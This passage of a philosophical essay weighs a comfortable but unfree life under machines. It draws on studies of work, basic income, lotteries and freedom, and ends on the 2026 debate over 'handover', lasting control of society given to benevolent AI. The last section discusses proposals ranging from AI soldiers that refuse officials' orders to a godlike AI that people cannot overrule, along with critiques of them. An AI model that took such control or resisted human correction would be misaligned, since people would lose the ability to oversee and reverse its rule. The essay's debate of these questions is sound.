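Danaher's third argument defends idleness itself, on the grounds that someone who doesn't need a wage can live as they choose, free of manipulation by employers and advertisers. But this assumes that nobody else takes the employer's place. A pampered prisoner has no boss, yet lives under a keeper with far more power than any boss. The argument therefore supports a life of games for free people much better than it does for prisoners.

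Danaher argues that withdrawing into such a life looks selfish only while other people have to work to support it. He also cites trials of basic income, in which recipients did not become idle. But those recipients still lived in societies full of jobs and could look forward to using what they learned, so the trials are weak evidence of how people would behave if they never could.

### Whether chosen obstacles have real stakes

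Many people feel that a life would be thin if it held only efforts like running a race, in which failure does little harm, and none like a doctor's, in which a mistake may kill someone. Danaher and Nyholm's account of achievement at work, in *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020), helps to show what would be missing. They hold that an achievement is greater if the result is valuable, if the person brought it about by more than luck, if it took effort or time, and if they did it voluntarily. Automation opens an "achievement gap" when it takes these away. For example, someone who walks a warehouse along a route that an algorithm planned works hard, but deserves less credit than someone who also planned the route.

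The middle column below gives their view of automated jobs, and the last applies their list to games.

| What adds to an achievement | Effect of automating jobs | Could games restore it? |
|---|---|---|
| A valuable result | Many workers move to less valuable tasks | No, if games are trivial by definition |
| The person's own contribution | Machines do the decisive part | Yes, if the rules forbid their help |
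| Effort, time and attention | Usually less, or misdirected | Yes |
| Free choice | Little direct change | Yes, more fully than most jobs do |

Danaher and Nyholm count championships in the board game Go as real achievements because winning shows excellence, even though the results are neither good nor bad for the world. But they also say that nobody earns more praise by making a task arbitrarily harder. Someone who types letters with his elbows, for example, achieves nothing extra. One might therefore doubt the third entry for games, but games may differ because thousands of people have faced the same obstacles, so everyone can see how good a player is.

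Games could therefore restore most of what makes achievement valuable, but they could not give people the experience of having made the world better. On an objective-list theory of well-being, people would lose a real good, but only one of many.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, would rather people's efforts still had real consequences. In 2009 he finished a series of essays on "fun theory", his name for the study of what would make a future worth living in, which he summarized in *31 Laws of Fun* as advice to people who write about utopias. He argues that making a video game easier doesn't always improve it, so a good future would remove drudgery and leave difficult challenges. A series of great games would not make a life story, because nothing carries over from one to the next. He also thinks most people dislike being overshadowed, so superior minds should stay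 out of human pursuits, and the world should run on stable rules instead of constant help. Even offering help can do harm, because a challenge feels less real when there is an easy way round it, whether or not people take it.

These laws rest on intuition and examples from fiction, but they describe well what a game lacks. Keeping the stakes real, however, could harm other people. A surgeon is needed because patients may die without her. If a machine could save more of them, she could stay needed only if some patients died who might have lived. Danaher similarly argues that if self-driving cars are safer, nobody has a right to endanger other people for the satisfaction of driving. When machines are better at helping, people who care about those in need have a moral reason to let the machines do it.

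However, people can have something at stake without putting anyone else in danger. A climber risks only her own life, and a goalkeeper who misses an easy save lets down ten friends. If the machines allowed such activities, people would still have a great deal to lose, though nobody would need them to climb or play.

### Chess and Go

Machines have been able to beat the best human chess players since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Any phone can now run a program that would beat every human player. People still play, and Chess.com, the largest site for the game, passed 100 million registered accounts in December 2022. Many of those accounts are inactive, and the pandemic and a popular television series attracted many newcomers, so the figure doesn't show how much chess means to people. But it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people lose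 interest in a challenge once machines have mastered it.

Online chess also counts against Yudkowsky's law about easy ways round obstacles. Every player could look up the best move in another window, but players treat this as cheating, and the sites ban people for it. Refusing help alone may feel artificial, as Yudkowsky says, but a whole community that refuses it together can apparently make the obstacle feel real again.

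In Go, the most famous reaction to losing to a machine was despair. Lee Sedol, who had won eighteen world titles, lost 4–1 to Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo in March 2016 and announced his retirement in November 2019. Danaher and Nyholm report that he saw no point in continuing because he would not be at the top even if he became number one. The philosopher Carissa Véliz wrote that AlphaGo's victory, unlike the conquest of a disease, did not feel like a win for humanity.

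Other professionals kept competing, including Ke Jie, who was the top-ranked Go player when AlphaGo beat him in 2017. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin et al., 2023) analyzed millions of professional moves and found that players' decisions became better and more original after superhuman Go programs appeared. These results show that the players were still learning, but not whether they enjoyed the game as much as before.

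Lee had played to be the best there was, and he lost that when a machine could beat him. Most players never had it to lose. An amateur in a Seoul park always knew that thousands of people could beat him, so a machine that could do it too changed little for him.

Chess players are still needed by other people. A club player wants an opponent who can be surprised and will have a drink afterward, and professionals make a living because audiences prefer to watch humans. Chess therefore shows that people can enjoy a pastime in which machines excel, but it is weaker evidence about professions in which people want the product itself.

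### Mathematics in the fall of 2026

AI overtook much of mathematics within a few months. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points. In September, an AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. On October 6, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts with solutions to almost 400 problems. An association for human mathematics with about a thousand members responded that mathematicians had not wanted this work done, according to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg's summary of a New York Times essay by Ezra Klein.

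Three doctoral students at MIT, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026), surveyed 268 young mathematicians at nearly 60 institutions between September 17 and October 8 for *Early career researcher responses to AI in math*. About 85 percent were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. Of the 266 who answered a question about staying in academic mathematics, 69.9 percent said they had become less likely to stay over the previous couple of months.

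That figure is only a rough guide. The survey spread through colleagues, mailing lists and group chats, so worried people may have been more likely to reply. Its creators describe it as an informal temperature check, and respondents were not asked for a reason. However, almost everyone answered before OpenAI's release of October 6, which is very unlikely to have made them more hopeful.

Many of the written comments concern jobs. One person imagined a university choosing between spending $2,000 on computing and paying a postdoc $40,000 a year. Others feared that hiring committees could no longer tell who was talented. A secure income for everyone would remove much of this worry, so we can learn little from these comments about how pampered prisoners would feel.

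The comments about meaning are more relevant. One respondent spent two weeks on a technical proof that turned out to be wrong, and an AI immediately found a much shorter one. The respondent now feels that such proofs are meaningless and has stopped attempting them alone. Another, who had written up proofs that an AI discovered, said, "I am not proud of them." A third felt insulted when professors handed over AI-generated proofs to check, because the respondent was no longer a collaborator but was just checking a machine's work. One compared reading such a proof to crossing a bridge between two peaks without ever touching the rocks in the valley.

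Other respondents were untroubled. One wrote, "I just wanted to know, and however I get to know is fine." Another argued that people who would quit because AI is better at mathematics cannot really believe the subject is beautiful in itself. A third was excited to see questions answered but missed the struggle with them. These people evidently did mathematics for different reasons, and AI threatens some of those reasons much more than others.

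Brandenberger and colleagues also asked whether people would still want the career if their main creative task were "proof digestion", or explaining AI's proofs to the community. Several commenters doubted that people would enjoy this or that anyone would pay for it on a large scale. One hoped that good teaching would finally get more respect.

People can play a new game of chess every evening, but a community can discover a theorem only once, and no change of rules can alter that. Respondents described abandoning projects or hiding their work from colleagues because they feared someone would ask an AI to finish it first. An amateur could still prove old theorems without looking up the answers, as students always have, and might enjoy it. But she would seldom be the first to know something, which was why many mathematicians did mathematics. If the machines kept their results secret so that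 she could find them herself, everyone else who wanted the answers would have to wait for her.

### Being needed by someone in particular

Psychologists use the word "mattering" for the sense that other people notice us, care what happens to us and depend on us. Rosenberg and McCullough introduced the idea in *Mattering* (1981), which found that adolescents who felt they mattered to their parents had higher self-esteem and were less depressed. Depression can also make a teenager feel ignored, so the study doesn't prove that mattering protects anyone. But the idea fits the Rohingya men whose sense of worth to their families rose when they earned money, and the volunteers who benefited more when they felt appreciated.

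Machines that did all the work would mainly threaten the third part, dependence. People could still notice and love one another, but they would no longer rely on one another for food, money or advice. They could still need one another in the way that Bostrom's gift of purpose addresses, where someone wants a thing from a particular person and would not accept it from anyone else. How much of this need would survive depends on whether people would also accept friendship and comfort from machines.

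Some evidence suggests that people want sympathy from a human being. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues gave more than 6,000 people sympathetic AI-written replies and told some of them that the author was human. Those who believed this found the replies more empathic and supportive. The words were equally good in both cases, so people apparently valued the thought that somebody had cared enough to write. Even suspecting that a human author had used AI made a reply less comforting.

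People can take comfort from a machine even when they know it is one. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas et al., 2025) found that talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as much as talking to another person, largely because users felt heard, but the experiments were short. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang et al., 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks and found that those who used a chatbot most were lonelier and spent less time with other people. Participants decided how long to talk, so the reason may be that lonely people turn to chatbots more.

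These studies look at the person who receives comfort, but the person who used to give it may lose more. A woman who tells her troubles to a machine every night feels heard, but the friend she used to call has one fewer person relying on him. They might not notice the change. Yudkowsky warned against artificially perfect partners for a related reason. He argued that dealing with other people's minds is among the most complex things anyone does, and that a life with less of it would lose some of its complexity.

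A designer could try to make people feel needed by building companions that seemed to need them. Like Hsee's useless bridge, this would work only while the owner believed the need was real.

Ritual is much safer from replacement by machines. A machine could conduct a funeral without a mistake, but the mourners come because they knew the dead man, and nobody else could attend in their place. The same is true of a grandfather's blessing or a seat at a family table. These occasions don't depend on skill, so a more capable substitute doesn't threaten them, but they take up only a few days a year.

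Raising children takes decades, and for many people it is their strongest experience of being needed. It is less secure than ritual because the child's interests count too, whereas an adult who prefers a clumsy friend to a skillful machine is the only one who has to live with the result. If machines raised happier and healthier children, parents who insisted on doing it themselves would be like drivers who refused to give up the wheel, unless children need to be loved by their own parents.

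## How much security is worth beside work and freedom

The ambitious reading of the prisoner comparison implies that people should accept more hunger and illness to keep their work and freedom. Whether they should depends partly on how much material security is worth, and people who have always had enough to eat may underrate it.

In very poor places, people's survival can depend on security. The charity GiveDirectly gave one-off payments of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households in rural Kenya, in villages chosen at random. In 2025, Walker, Miguel and other economists reported that the payments had cut deaths before the age of one by 48 percent. Surveys of life satisfaction don't record this benefit because infants can't answer them, so a comparison based only on those surveys leaves out part of the harm poverty does.

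Adults who receive money feel only slightly better. *World Happiness Report 2026* (2026), a commentary by the research group Happier Lives Institute on the annual country ranking of the same name, puts the average effect of cash transfers on people in extreme poverty at about 0.09 standard deviations. A standard deviation, which measures how widely people's scores are spread, is often about two points on a 0-to-10 scale of life satisfaction, so the gain would be less than a fifth of a point. The Rohingya refugees who got cash without work had a similarly small gain.

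### Trials of a basic income

In richer countries, researchers have tested regular payments that people keep whether or not they work. The table covers trials by Finland's social insurance agency, the American group OpenResearch (main results published in 2024), and the German Institute for Economic Research (reported in 2025).

| Trial | Recipients | Payment | Effect on work | Effect on well-being |
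|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people | €560 a month for two years | About six more days of work in a year | Life satisfaction of 7.3, against 6.8 in the control group |
| Texas and Illinois, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people on low incomes | $1,000 a month for three years | One to two hours a week less | Less stress at first, no lasting gain in mental health |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 107 people living alone | €1,200 a month for three years | No clear change | Higher life satisfaction and better mental health |

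The Finnish trial comes closest to testing security on its own. The payment was roughly what recipients already got as unemployment benefit, but they no longer had to meet an employment office's requirements and could keep the payment if they found a job. Recipients were clearly more satisfied than the control group. But only about 31 percent of recipients and 20 percent of the control group answered the survey, so the difference may partly reflect who chose to reply.

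The American result deserves more weight than the German one. OpenResearch compared its recipients with 2,000 similar people who got $50 a month, and by the second year it could rule out even very small improvements in mental health. The German trial had few recipients, and all of them had applied for a basic income, so they may have expected it to make them happier. But the American trial began during the pandemic, when the government was also sending money to the control group, and those payments may have hidden some of the benefit.

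None of these trials offered security for life. It would be unwise to abandon a career for three years of payments, so it isn't surprising that most recipients kept working. GiveDirectly has promised some Kenyan villages a basic income for twelve years, but at about 75 cents a day, nobody could afford to be idle. Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that people there were working no less overall after two years, though many had moved from wage labor to their own businesses.

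### What winning the lottery does

Lottery prizes can be much larger than any basic income, and the money can last for decades. Chance also decides who wins, so researchers can separate the effect of money from the traits that make some people both rich and cheerful.

The best study is Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini's *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020), which analyzed survey answers from 3,362 Swedish lottery players who had won a total of $277 million after tax. In one lottery, it compared each big winner with people of the same sex and age who had held the same number of tickets in the same draw. In the others, it compared winners of larger and smaller prizes awarded under the same rules. Most of the useful comparisons involved prizes of $100,000 to $800,000. The survey reached people 5 to 22 years after the draw, and the invitation did not mention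 lotteries, so few winners would have thought of their answers as a judgment on how winning had affected them.

| Outcome | Gain per $100,000, in standard deviations | Gain in points on the scale used | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | 0.09 (scale of 1 to 6) | Under 0.001 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.037 | 0.07 (0 to 10) | 0.009 |
| Happiness | 0.016 | 0.03 (0 to 10) | 0.26 |
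| Mental health | 0.013 | 0.07 (12 to 48) | 0.42 |

At this rate, a $400,000 prize would raise life satisfaction by nearly 0.3 points, a modest gain. The effect was, if anything, larger than average among people who had won at least eleven years earlier, so winners do not simply get used to being richer, at least in how they judge their lives. Most of the improvement seems to come from feeling better about money, since the effect shrank by 73 percent when Lindqvist and colleagues adjusted for satisfaction with finances.

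The effects on happiness and mental health were small enough to be due to chance. This helps explain a famous 1978 study that many people remember as proof that money doesn't matter. Philip Brickman and two colleagues compared 22 Illinois lottery winners with 22 of their neighbors and found no clear difference in happiness. Lindqvist and colleagues recalculated that result per $100,000 and got 0.014 standard deviations, almost exactly their own figure for happiness. Brickman's team had asked about happiness, but the Swedish winners gained mainly in how they rated their lives.

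Chan and colleagues report that between 85 and 89 percent of lottery winners kept working in several American and Swedish studies. The average prize ranged from just under $400,000 in Sweden to $7.2 million in one American study, where those who kept working had won an average of $5.2 million. Winners were more likely to keep working if work was central to their identity or their job was rewarding, and older winners were more likely to retire. Many Swedish winners used the money to take a few weeks of unpaid leave or to shorten their hours.

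Chan and colleagues also cite an estimate that lottery winners spend only about 11 percent of their unearned income on extra leisure. But Golosov, Graber, Mogstad and Novgorodsky (2024) used American tax records and found that winners cut their earnings by about fifty cents for every extra dollar of unearned income. Winners can therefore stay in work and still work much less.

Chan and colleagues argue that these choices show work has value apart from pay, and they call purely material policies such as a basic income valuable but highly insufficient. The lottery studies show that most people who could afford to stop working would rather not, at least while their friends and neighbors are at work, but not that the few who stopped were worse off or that anyone would miss a job in a society where nobody had one.

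Swedish winners also differ from people whom machines had lifted out of poverty. Sweden already guaranteed the winners health care and a basic income, so their prizes show what more money does for people who are already secure. Security probably matters more, because it protects people from losses, and losses may hurt more than gains of the same size help. *Long-run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-being* (Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini, 2018), an earlier draft of the Swedish paper, cites a study from Botswana in which a currency devaluation cut people's real incomes and badly damaged their well-being. Lotteries don't impose losses like these, so they can't be used to test whether losses and gains have equal effects.

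### Whether freedom can wait until people are fed

Rulers have often argued that hungry people need food before they need freedom. In 1943 the psychologist Abraham Maslow gave this idea its best-known scientific form. He ranked human needs from food and safety at the bottom to self-fulfillment at the top, and thought people would attend to the higher needs once they had largely met the lower ones. If he was right, freedom would do little for the poor, and the prisoner's secure life would be an improvement for them.

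Louis Tay and Ed Diener tested this in *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), using survey answers from about 61,000 people in 123 countries. They measured six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery, and autonomy. For autonomy, they asked, among other questions, whether people had chosen how to spend their time the day before. They checked whether meeting one need went with greater well-being only among people who had met the others.

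Meeting each need was associated with largely the same benefit whether or not the other needs were met, so hungry people who had some say over their day felt better than hungry people who had none. Maslow was partly right about the order, because people tend to get food and safety first. But they seem to benefit from autonomy and friendship long before those needs are met, just as they benefit from one vitamin while still short of another.

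This finding counts against telling poor people that freedom can wait, and equally against saying that security is worthless to people who aren't free, since those with little autonomy also benefited from having enough to eat. But it compares different people at one time, so it can't show that autonomy caused the better moods. The autonomy it measured, choosing how to spend the previous day, is also a small freedom that most pampered prisoners would have.

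Of these needs, food and shelter were most closely linked to how people rated their lives, while social support and respect were most closely linked to how often they felt good. Diener (2010), in *Wealth and happiness across the world*, similarly reported that income predicted life ratings fairly well but feelings only weakly. Feelings depended most on learning, autonomy, respect, using one's skills and having people to count on. The choice of a single measure therefore partly determines how security compares with freedom, because life ratings give more weight to security and reports of feelings give more weight to freedom and company.

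### What income would make up for losing a job

Economists compare losses and gains by converting both into points on the same scale, usually life satisfaction. They commonly assume that satisfaction rises with the natural logarithm of income, so that each doubling adds the same amount however rich a person already is. Suppose a loss lowers satisfaction by *u* points and one unit of log income adds *y* points. Multiplying a person's income by *m* then adds *y* × ln(*m*) points. To offset the loss exactly, this gain must equal *u*, which gives

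*m* = exp(*u*/*y*).

If *u* is 0.6 and *y* is 0.4, for example, income must rise to about four and a half times its old level.

*The Origins of Happiness* (2018), by Andrew Clark, Richard Layard and three colleagues, combines large surveys from several rich countries. Unemployment lowered life satisfaction by about 0.7 points on a 0-to-10 scale, beyond the effect of the lost income. Doubling a person's income raised it by less than 0.2 points, so *y* was below 0.29. On these figures, an unemployed person would need more than eleven times their old income to be as satisfied as before.

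Lindqvist and colleagues estimate from Swedish lottery data that a one-unit increase in log income raises life satisfaction by 0.38 standard deviations, or about 0.73 points. With that estimate, the necessary multiple is much lower, at 2.6. It falls further with a smaller estimate of the harm, such as the quarter of a point that Hetschko's team found among older Germans.

| Loss from unemployment, in points | Gain from one unit of log income, in points | Income multiple needed |
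|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Under 0.29 (surveys) | Over 11 |
| 0.7 | 0.73 (Swedish lottery) | 2.6 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 (Swedish lottery) | 1.4 |

Someone who used to earn $40,000 a year would need at least $440,000 according to the first row and about $104,000 according to the second.

The lottery figure is the better one for this purpose. Many surveys record only a single year's income, which is a poor guide to what people can count on, so they make income look less important than it is. Some analyses also hold health or housing constant, although money helps to buy both. When Lindqvist and colleagues averaged household income over eleven years, ordinary differences in income predicted life satisfaction about as strongly as lottery money did. For happiness, lottery money had only about a third of the effect that ordinary differences suggested. Replacing correlations with causal estimates can therefore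 raise or lower the estimated effect of income, depending on the survey and measure used.

Even a good causal estimate leaves the multiple very uncertain, because the formula is exponential. If the Swedish figure for log income is about as imprecise as the study's main result, the true value could easily be as low as 0.19 or as high as 1.3. The multiple for a loss of 0.7 points could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 40.

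The formula could also overstate or understate how much compensation people would need in a world without work. If the norm to work disappeared, people without jobs would need less. But lottery winners become richer than their neighbors as well as richer than before. If machines made everyone rich, nobody would have that advantage, and each extra dollar would probably add less.

The formula also breaks down for very large gains. The Swedish players rated their lives at 7.2 on average. If machines multiplied everyone's income by a hundred, a gain of 0.73 points per unit of log income would take the average to 10.6 on a scale that ends at 10. So a defender of the kept life cannot assume that enough wealth would make up for any loss.

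Because the formula multiplies income, compensating a poor person for lost work takes less money than compensating a rich one, whatever the exact multiple. At a multiple of 2.6, a farmer who lives on $1,000 a year would need another $1,600, while an accountant on $100,000 would need another $160,000. A machine economy could therefore make the farmer better off on balance, despite the loss of their work, long before it did the same for the accountant, whose income is closer to that of many people who write about the dangers of comfort.

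### What income would make up for losing freedom

The same method can estimate the value of freedom, although the evidence is weaker. The usual source is the World Happiness Report, which ranks countries by how people rate their own lives on average, from 0 (the worst possible life for them) to 10 (the best). In the 2026 edition, *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026) uses six factors to explain 2,365 yearly averages from 155 countries. Together, the six factors account for about three-quarters of the variation.

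Freedom is measured as the share of people in a country, from 0 to 1, who say they are satisfied with how much choice they have over how they live. In the equation for a country's average life rating, the coefficient on this share is 1.546, and the coefficient on log income per person is 0.297. If the share fell from 90 to 60 percent, the average life rating would be lower by 0.3 × 1.546, or 0.46 points. Income per person would have to rise to exp(0.46/0.297), or nearly five times its old level, to offset this.

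Helliwell and colleagues also publish a version that accounts for how often people feel good or bad. In that version, the coefficient on freedom drops to 0.734 and the one on income rises slightly.

| Estimates used | Freedom | Log income | Multiple for a fall from 90 to 60 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | 1.546 | 0.297 | 4.8 |
| Model that also includes emotions | 0.734 | 0.328 | 2.0 |
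| Main model for freedom, Swedish lottery for income | 1.546 | 0.73 | 1.9 |

The second row probably undervalues freedom. Helliwell and colleagues infer that freedom improves people's ratings largely by making them feel good more often. If so, adjusting for good feelings removes much of the benefit the calculation is meant to measure. The last row combines a comparison of whole countries with an experiment on individual Swedes, so it shows only how sensitive the answer is. Random error also affects the results: varying the income coefficient in the main model within its usual margin moves the first answer from about 3 to about 16.

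The calculation gives no answer when daily feelings are the measure. People report more laughter, enjoyment and interest in countries where more of them are satisfied with their freedom, but not in richer countries once the other factors are held constant. The coefficient on income is very slightly negative, so no amount of extra income could make up for a loss of freedom in this calculation.

Comparisons between countries cannot settle how much freedom is worth. The World Happiness Report describes its six factors as correlations, not clean causal estimates. Freedom may make people satisfied, but satisfied people may also feel freer, and good government could produce both. The model also holds life expectancy and social support constant. Since richer countries can pay for better hospitals, this counts some of the benefit of wealth as a benefit of health and understates the value of money.

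The same people answer the questions about freedom and about their lives, so a cheerful person might rate both highly. To test whether this explained the pattern, Helliwell and colleagues split each country's respondents at random into two halves and used one half's answers about freedom and other social conditions to predict the other half's life ratings. The coefficients fell by less than 6 percent, which shows that individual temperament doesn't produce the pattern. The test can't rule out a national habit of answering cheerfully, because that would affect both halves alike.

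The question about freedom is also a poor measure of what a pampered prisoner lacks. It asks whether people are satisfied with their freedom, and those who have never had an alternative may well say yes. It doesn't mention voting, leaving, or whether anyone could overrule them. In the 2026 ranking, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and the United States are adjacent, with averages between 6.816 and 6.821, although the first two are monarchies whose people cannot vote out their rulers. Three averages are not enough to show whether political freedom matters little to life ratings, or matters a good deal but oil wealth made up for the lack of it.

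### Sums, thresholds and strict priority

Even perfect estimates would not settle how to combine them. The compensation formula is a weighted sum, so a large enough gain in one good can make up for any loss in another. Many people think some losses cannot be made up for in this way, and philosophers have proposed other rules for those losses.

John Rawls gave the best-known alternative in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He held that a just society must secure equal basic liberties for everyone, including the vote, free speech, freedom of conscience and protection from arbitrary arrest, before it arranges its economy to benefit the worst-off. This order is strict, so a society may limit a basic liberty only to protect liberty, never to make people richer.

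Rawls made an exception for very poor societies, which he thought might have to restrict some liberties to reach the conditions in which everyone can enjoy them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he allowed that meeting people's basic needs might come even before the liberties, at least as far as people need this to understand and use their rights. He otherwise put liberty first, partly because he thought money matters less as people get richer, while their interest in running their own lives grows. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in 1973 that this does not justify giving liberty strict priority. Reasonable people in a fairly comfortable society might still want to give up some political liberty for a large material gain, and Rawls had not shown that they would be wrong.

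The pampered prisoner's society would be unjust under a strict priority for liberty, however rich it was. But Rawls's rule is about what institutions may do to people, not how well a person's life goes, so someone could accept it and still think the prisoner has a good life. Rawls also thought that people who lack long-term security and the chance of meaningful work lose their self-respect and their sense of belonging to their society, and he wanted the government to provide jobs when the market did not.

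A threshold rule is less demanding than strict priority. It sets a minimum for each good, rules out any arrangement that falls below one, and allows ordinary trade-offs above them. The rules can lead to three different winners among the same three societies, as these invented scores out of ten show.

| Society | Material security | Freedom |
|---|---|---|
| Kept by machines | 10 | 3 |
| Modest and fairly free | 6 | 6 |
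| Poor and very free | 2 | 9 |

If the scales are weighted equally, the kept society scores highest, with 13 points to the others' 12 and 11. Requiring at least 4 on each scale rules out the kept and poor societies and leaves the modest one. If freedom has strict priority, the poor society ranks first. Rawls's later version, simplified, would first require that people's basic needs be met and then choose the freest of the remaining societies, which is again the modest one. But small changes can reverse these results. If freedom counts one and a half times as much as security, the poor society has the highest weighted sum. If the minimum is 3 instead of 4, the kept society meets it and has the most points.

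Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, applies thresholds to an economy in which AI can do most intellectual work. Ruan, who works at Harvard's Human Flourishing Program, argues that prices and output would then say less and less about whether people live well. She wants governments and companies to report the effects of AI on health, money, relationships, meaning and the natural world separately, and to add them up only for a particular decision, with the weights made public. A good total is not enough, because an arrangement must also respect four kinds of floor:

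- Basic floors cover health, material security and protection from severe isolation or distress.
- Agency floors cover freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, the ability to leave, and appeal to a human being.
- Distributional floors prevent small gains for many people from outweighing severe harm to a minority.
- Planetary floors protect natural conditions that money cannot restore.

Institutions could set the floors as fixed limits, give them strict priority, grant someone a veto, or impose penalties that grow steeply below the floors. Ruan holds that a large gain in entertainment or convenience cannot make up for coercion or the loss of basic health.

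The pampered prisoner's life would fail this test because a person who cannot leave is below the agency floor. Ruan has no floor for employment and judges the end of work by what replaces it. She sees idleness as a loss, but the change can still be good if machines remove unwanted labor and new institutions supply the income, esteem, company and purpose that jobs used to provide. Happy retirees support her view of idleness, but her objection to confinement has to be a moral one.

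Tay and Diener found that meeting each need added about as much to well-being whether or not the others were met, roughly as in a weighted sum. Their data give no sign of a floor, such as a level of freedom below which food stops helping. Defenders of floors therefore can't appeal to how people feel and have to argue that some losses wrong people even when other gains make up for them.

Someone also has to set the floors, and Ruan leaves this to constitutions, democratic decisions and the communities affected. People under a keeper that could overrule them would have a veto only as long as the keeper honored it. Floors cannot rank two arrangements that each breach one of them. A family that is hungry now and would be fed but confined under machines has to choose between breaching a basic floor and breaching the agency floor, with no way to tell from the floors which is worse. A prosperous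 family in a free country has both floors met today, so under the same rule it should plainly refuse the machines' care.

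## Whether to give up control in exchange for security

Rulers have long offered protection to people who give up control of their own affairs, and philosophers have long argued about whether people should accept. A hungry family would face a similar choice if machines offered to feed them but also confined them.

1. People who govern themselves are in serious danger.
2. A keeper much stronger than they are could protect them.
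3. It could do so only if they gave up the power to overrule it.
4. The protection is worth more to them than that power.
5. So they should give it up.

Defenders of giving up control in exchange for security usually concentrate on the danger. Whether security requires giving up control matters just as much, because people who can be protected and keep control have no reason to give it up.

### From Hobbes to the Grand Inquisitor

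Thomas Hobbes wrote the classic defense of giving up control for security, *Leviathan* (1651), in exile from the English Civil War. He thought that without a ruler strong enough to frighten everyone, people would attack one another out of fear and nobody would bother to farm or build. He concluded that they would do better to submit to a sovereign whom they could not depose. Hobbes admitted that a sovereign might treat them badly, but he thought the abuses of any government were slight next to the miseries of civil war. He also argued that no king can be rich or secure if his subjects are poor and weak, which gives a king a selfish reason to look after them. A keeper whose machines did all the work and the fighting would not have that reason.

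Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued in *The Social Contract* (1762) that being tranquil doesn't make a dungeon a good place to live. He wrote that the Greeks shut in the Cyclops's cave also lived peacefully while they waited to be eaten. The dungeon example is a reminder that people want more than peace, so someone who cares only about safety can ignore it. But even that person has to worry about the cave, because peace under a stronger power may not last.

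In the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840), Alexis de Tocqueville described a mild despotism that would provide for people's security, arrange their pleasures, manage their main concerns and keep them in permanent childhood. He did not think elections would cure this, because people who had stopped running their own affairs would no longer be able to choose their rulers well. Scandinavians have had generous welfare states for generations and still vote governments out, which counts against the strongest version of his prediction, although they also run those welfare states themselves.

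The Grand Inquisitor in Fyodor Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880) argues eloquently for giving up freedom in exchange for security, a conclusion Dostoevsky detested. In a story told by one of the brothers, Christ returns to Seville and the Inquisitor arrests him. The Inquisitor tells him that freedom makes most people wretched, and that they will eventually beg the Church to enslave them and feed them. The evidence on autonomy doesn't support this psychological claim. Tay and Diener found that even hungry people felt better if they had some say over their day. The Inquisitor's scheme also requires a small class of rulers who know the truth and suffer for it. If machines ruled instead, nobody would have to suffer in that way, which makes their offer more tempting than the Inquisitor's.

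### The dispute over handover

In the fall of 2026, writers on AI began to argue about the same bargain, which they called handover. It means deliberately giving lasting control over how society is run to AI systems that are trusted to be benevolent. Its best-known defender, the blogger Scott Alexander, published an essay on it in October. He thinks well-behaved AIs being in charge might best serve people's own interests, though he rejects the idea that AIs should replace humanity.

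Alexander regards government as a service that supplies order, coordination and redistribution. Most people would let robots collect the garbage if robots did it better, and he sees no reason to treat legislators differently. He suspects that people who recoil from robot legislators are thinking like nationalists, who want a leader of their own kind so that they can feel they are on top.

Alexander describes five arrangements, ordered by how much control people would hand over. In the mildest, AI soldiers are loyal to democracy itself and would refuse to help any official seize power. He calls this "Kemalist", after Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. The name is apt, because these soldiers would have to decide when democracy needs protecting. But it hurts his case, because Turkish officers who saw themselves as guardians of Atatürk's republic overthrew elected governments in 1960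 and 1980.

A bolder arrangement would let an AI run for president. Alexander asks readers to imagine a candidate that cannot lie, wants nothing for itself and agrees with them more than any human candidate does, and challenges them to say why they would vote against it. Under another arrangement, each citizen would have an AI representative that voted as the citizen would after thousands of hours of study, and the citizen could always overrule it. Under the most extreme, people would ask a godlike AI to arrange the world as it saw fit, once they were satisfied that it was fully on their side.

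These arrangements differ in kind, because only some of them let people take back control. Voters can remove a president at the next election, at least if soldiers enforce the result, and a citizen who can overrule a representative has kept control. People living under the godlike AI could do neither. A town can dismiss the company that collects its garbage, so the comparison with services fits the milder proposals well but the godlike AI badly.

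The writer Ruxandra Teslo thinks even the happiest versions of handover leave little to hope for. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) reads Alexander as favoring the godlike AI. She describes its subjects as people kept in comfort in a civilization they no longer direct. She asks what democracy could mean there, at what point most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement, and how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. In San Francisco, she met someone building AI at a large laboratory who saw permanent rule by a machine as humanity's only future. He told her that he didn't prefer this outcome, but that it was much better than everyone dying.

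Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, calls this resignation the silent consensus. In a Harvard lecture that OpenAI published as *The Silent Consensus*, with a note that the views were his own, he imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can. Human managers would only slow it down, so competition would push them out. Once this had happened everywhere, people would be passengers in a very comfortable car that they could not steer. Ball rejects that future even if the driver is kind. He argues that citizens don't lose their standing because a neighbor has better judgment, and that civilization belongs to the people whose ancestors built it.

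The argument from citizenship is the better of the two. It explains why a clever machine has no automatic right to rule, but not why citizens shouldn't be allowed to vote for it to rule. The argument from inheritance is weaker because heirs often appoint a trustee to manage what they own, though they can take a bad trustee to court. Ball grants that nobody controls the whole world today and that it is hard to describe how people would keep control alongside far more intelligent machines.

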